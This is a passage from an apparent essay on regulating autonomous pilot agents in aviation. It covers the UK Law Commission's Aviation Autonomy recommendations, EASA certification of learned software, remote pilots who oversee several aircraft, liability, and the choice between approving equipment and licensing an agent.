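| Shows that the holder can fly | Yes, with enough evidence | The manufacturer, which supplies the evidence |
| Permits certain flights and not others | Yes, within stated limits | The operator, which keeps flights inside the limits |
| Gives one person the final say | Partly, since it can decide but only with authority that people have delegated | A remote pilot or the operator |
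| Provides someone to explain the flight | Partly, through its log | The operator and the manufacturer |
| Discourages carelessness | No | The companies, which can lose money and approvals |
| Lets the authorities stop a bad pilot | Yes, for every copy at once | The regulator, which has to ground the aircraft |
| Helps the pilot resist the employer | Only if the operator can't change the important settings | The regulator, which decides what to lock |

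If a thousand aircraft ran the same version of a pilot agent, suspending it would ground all of them, so a regulator might hesitate to act over a small fault. The final report on the same project, the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), describes this problem in air traffic services. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) generally has to keep those services running, so it withdraws a provider's certificate only as a last resort, and the law provides lesser penalties for lesser offences. The Law Commission recommends similar penalties for companies that manage drone traffic. Pilot agents would also need lesser penalties, such as a fine for the manufacturer or a ban on flights in the conditions where the fault matters.

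### Rules written for people

The CAA and the Department for Transport asked the Law Commission to find the gaps in British law before highly automated aircraft arrived in large numbers. The chapter on the Rules of the Air in the Commission's 2024 consultation begins with the difficulty of applying rules written for humans to machines. Some of a pilot's duties look easy to automate, such as checking the fuel regularly or making sure the aircraft is clear of ice before take-off. Others are written for someone with a human body. Pilots are expected to speak their radio calls, and on the ground they have to read a marshaller's hand signals. If a military aircraft intercepts a flight by rocking its wings and flashing its lights, the pilot should do the same in reply and follow.

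Under the right-of-way rules, an aircraft must give way to another that it knows is having difficulty manoeuvring, and a powered aircraft must give way to one that is towing something. An agent could satisfy every formula about direction and distance and still break these rules by failing to notice a tow rope.

The Law Commission considered three ways to adapt the rules:

- Parliament and the regulator could amend the existing rules for everybody, which would keep a single code but mean reviewing a great deal of legislation while the technology was still changing.
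- The CAA could apply only the rules that suit each operation and add conditions of its own, which is flexible but slow, and leaves other pilots less sure how a given aircraft will behave.
- Somebody could write a separate code, such as the digital flight rules that NASA proposed in 2020, under which aircraft exchange their positions and plans electronically.

In its final report, the Law Commission concluded that choosing the rules case by case works for now, partly because the CAA keeps control over which rules apply to each operation, and regulators and companies can learn from experience before anyone writes a fuller code. Another reason was that the Commission does not expect autonomous flight, which raises many of the deeper problems, in the medium term. It recommended a forum of regulators, companies and other airspace users to work out the long-term rules. It had recommended a similar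 forum for cars, after a consultation in which only 52% of respondents thought an automated car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid an accident.

### Certifying software that learned

The consultation also covers certifying autonomous systems and relies largely on work by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The Law Commission gives three reasons why learned components are hard to certify, and each has a counterpart in how regulators treat human pilots.

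A learned system may do something its developers did not predict and cannot explain. EASA distinguishes between what a system's users can explain and what its developers can explain, and the Law Commission thinks the developers' understanding matters more for certification. An examiner can ask a student pilot for reasons and judge whether they make sense, even though nobody can inspect the student's brain. With a neural network, the examiner has to rely on the developers, who may not know why it acted as it did.

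The system's behaviour also depends on the data it learned from. EASA and the company Daedalean proposed "learning assurance", under which certification would cover the training data and the development process as well as the finished system's behaviour. Regulators do something similar when they set a syllabus for human pilots. An instructor knows roughly what a lesson on stalls teaches, but researchers quoted by the Law Commission call the effect of a dataset's characteristics on a system's performance "notoriously complex and difficult to establish".

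Finally, some systems can keep changing in service. EASA's 2023 guidance covers only "frozen" models, which do not change in response to new data. This restriction is sensible, but people expect a newly licensed pilot to keep learning. The Law Commission doubts that systems that adapt in service will be usable in safety-critical roles, even in the long term.

EASA concluded in 2023 that existing certification rules could cover software that assists people or works alongside them, provided someone wrote the detailed standards, but that it would have to reconsider the question for more independent software. The Law Commission reached much the same view in 2026 and does not expect regulators to approve the most advanced AI in aviation for at least a decade. Software can already fly mock dogfights, but the forecast is about when regulators will give approval. It could be wrong if the evidence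 for the software's reliability improves faster than the Law Commission expects.

### A pilot who can't always step in

Under British law, a responsible person who can intervene and change an uncrewed aircraft's course is a remote pilot. If no remote pilot can intervene, the flight is autonomous. The final report keeps this division and counts nearly everyone who oversees an automated flight as a remote pilot, including the supervisors some companies envision, who would watch over many aircraft and rarely intervene.

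The remote pilot of a passenger flight would have the duties of an ordinary commander. The Law Commission recommends that remote pilots of air taxis hold a licence, make sure before departure that the aircraft is airworthy and properly loaded, and see that passengers get a safety briefing and fasten their seat belts. Remote pilots should also be able to authorise people on board to restrain a violent passenger. Flying an air taxi remotely while drunk would be a crime.

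This has the advantage that somebody always answers for the flight, but that person may not be able to do much. A remotely piloted aircraft has to cope when the radio link fails, and the Law Commission points out that this includes emergencies. According to the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation summary, a pre-programmed response to a lost link, such as flying home, does not make the flight autonomous under official guidance. So the law may still regard the flight as remotely piloted while the software is making every decision. An examination of that software would be useful even if fully autonomous flight never became legal.

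Overseeing several aircraft makes intervention harder. Suppose one pilot oversees twelve aircraft, and each needs attention for two minutes in every hour, at unrelated times. When one needs attention, the chance that at least one of the other eleven already does is 1 − (29/30)¹¹, or about 31%. In practice the times would be related, because a thunderstorm over the city would affect all twelve at once. The Law Commission would let the CAA decide case by case how many aircraft one pilot may oversee. It seems fair to require the operator to show that the pilot can handle the worst likely combination of simultaneous problems, since otherwise the pilot's main role would be to take the blame.

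Distance may also affect judgment. Respondents to the Law Commission's earlier work on remote driving worried that a driver in no personal danger would feel detached from the consequences. They also mentioned the loss of cues such as acceleration and engine noise. Examiners never test whether a pilot wants to survive the flight, and a remote pilot's survival doesn't depend on what happens to the aircraft.

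### When nobody can intervene

British law requires the operator of a medium-risk drone to allocate the remote pilot's duties to somebody for autonomous flights. The Law Commission thinks this makes little sense when there is no pilot to perform them. It recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can carry out the duties itself, such as avoiding any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, breaking off a flight that endangers people, and staying away from emergency services at work unless they give permission.

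This turns a person's legal duties into requirements on a machine. Model checking needs the same step and has the same translation problems. "Any risk" of collision, taken literally, would keep the aircraft on the ground, so the regulator would have to say what level of risk it means.

The Law Commission made no formal recommendation for higher-risk flights, which include all those carrying passengers, because it thought there was too much uncertainty. Its general view is that the pilot's duties should pass to the operator, which would make one organisation responsible for safety. The operator could delegate the practical work to ground staff or to a "flight supervisor" who has no power to intervene in the flight.

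Blanks and colleagues also think the operator should answer for the automation's decisions, because it buys, configures and runs the automation. They compare automation with maintenance, where an airline can pay another company to overhaul an engine but still has to make sure that the company does the work properly. They add that the operator would need some insight into how the software decides and a way to make it follow the airline's procedures.

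The comparison works less well when the fault is deep in the program. Suppose the Executive's old fuel reading had caused a crash. The operator would have bought an approved aircraft, used it as instructed, and had no realistic way to discover that one plan was missing a deletion. Only the manufacturer could have found the fault and removed it from everybody else's aircraft. If the operator had set the fuel reserve too low, the manufacturer might have done nothing wrong. An investigator needs to tell these cases apart. The Law Commission recommends mandatory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and air taxis, and it would help if these also stored the agent's version, settings, beliefs and chosen plans.

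Victims could claim compensation before anyone settles who was at fault. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline owes compensation for a passenger's death or injury, up to a certain amount, even if it was not at fault. British law also makes an aircraft's owner, or whoever leases it long-term, liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault. The Law Commission expects both sets of rules to work for uncrewed aircraft. Claims against manufacturers are less certain, because claimants have to rely on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission began a separate review of product liability in 2025.

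The duty to pay compensation is easier to reassign than the authority to command. Blanks and colleagues stress that American law gives the power to break rules in an emergency to the pilot in command, not to the operator as an organisation. Without a pilot, nobody would have that power unless the law gave it to somebody else. They suggest that the operator could write emergency actions into its procedures in advance and have the regulator approve them. The agent would then carry out a decision that people had already made. This would suit the ranking of harms that Dennis and colleagues gave their agent, but it leaves nobody with authority in an emergency that the procedures don't cover. Blanks and colleagues leave open whether software should ever have that authority. They cite a 2023 EASA opinion under which "a human is always in command".

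### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The British recommendations are not yet law. The Law Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026, and the government is due to give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year. A Civil Aviation Bill is separately before Parliament. The British government's *New laws set to modernise aviation and better protect passengers* (2026) describes new powers for the CAA to make safety rules more quickly, which could reduce the time it takes to turn the recommendations into regulations. The House of Commons was due to begin examining the Bill in committee on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Bill Would End Airline Liability Cap for Mobility Aids* (2026).

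International standards are written for aircraft with a remote pilot. The final report lists two sets from ICAO, both starting on 26 November 2026. One covers the airworthiness of remotely piloted aircraft and should allow manufacturers to certify the ground station separately from the aircraft. The other covers operations, including how these aircraft detect and avoid traffic, what happens in emergencies, how operators qualify, and how pilots establish and end the control link. The Law Commission expects Britain to adopt both. It kept the remote pilot as a legal role instead of creating a new one partly for consistency with the Chicago Convention.

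In August 2025 the FAA proposed going further for drones in the United States, with rules for routine flights beyond the visual line of sight under which nobody involved would need a pilot's certificate. The operating company would hold a permit or certificate and appoint a supervisor responsible for its operations, and the manufacturer would declare that the aircraft met accepted standards. The proposal covers low-flying drones of up to 1,320 pounds, not passenger aircraft. It would shift much of the role of a pilot's licence to companies, but it would not license any software.

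In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which again cover software that assists people or works with them, not software that replaces the pilot. Since 2019, a joint group from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on a process for developing and approving learned components, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The process will initially cover systems that finish learning before they enter service. A standard of this kind could specify how to build and test a runway detector, but it would not determine who is in command of the aircraft that uses it.

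### Approving equipment instead of a pilot

Companies have mostly avoided the question of licensing a machine by asking regulators to approve automated functions as part of the aircraft. The plans of Reliable Robotics and Wisk, for example, do not depend on a regulator treating the software as a pilot. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft. The FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023, and that November the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from the ground. Wisk, which Boeing owns, is developing a four-passenger air taxi that flies itself, and first flew its latest version in December 2025. It plans to have each person on the ground oversee several aircraft.

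This route has several advantages. It uses procedures that regulators already have, and a company can get one function approved and in service before it attempts the next. Other countries are more likely to accept the result because it fits the international standards. There is always a person whose licence the regulator can revoke. The route also suits software that depends on its hardware. A pilot licensed for one light aircraft can fly a similar one, but an agent that relies on particular sensors and turn rates would need new evidence for a different aircraft.

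The main weakness of equipment approval is that it tends to check each function against its own specification. A company could show that the runway detector, the route planner and the collision avoidance system all work without anyone checking whether the aircraft makes good decisions when a sick passenger, a closed runway and low fuel arrive together. Regulators have relied on the pilot for those decisions. Blanks and colleagues warn that engineering standards for aircraft systems and software may not transfer easily to decisions about traffic and weather, where operating experience matters. The more aircraft each remote pilot oversees, the less the pilot's judgment can make up for gaps between the functions.

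Licensing the agent would address that weakness, because a licence test covers the whole flight. It would also be easier to explain to passengers. But the word "licence" might suggest that the agent had taken over the pilot's accountability as well as the pilot's work, which would suit a manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame. Who would issue the licence is also unclear. In Europe, EASA approves most aircraft designs while national authorities issue most pilots' licences, so licensing an agent that was partly equipment and partly pilot would require both kinds of expertise.

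But the examination doesn't have to come with a licence. A regulator could require the complete agent to pass a pilot-style test before approving the aircraft. Experienced flight examiners would choose the scenarios, and engineers would check the proofs. The manufacturer would hold the approval and answer for the agent's design. The operator would hold its own certificate and answer for how it used the agent, but could not change any setting the examiners had relied on. A licensed remote pilot would remain in command wherever one person could realistically intervene.
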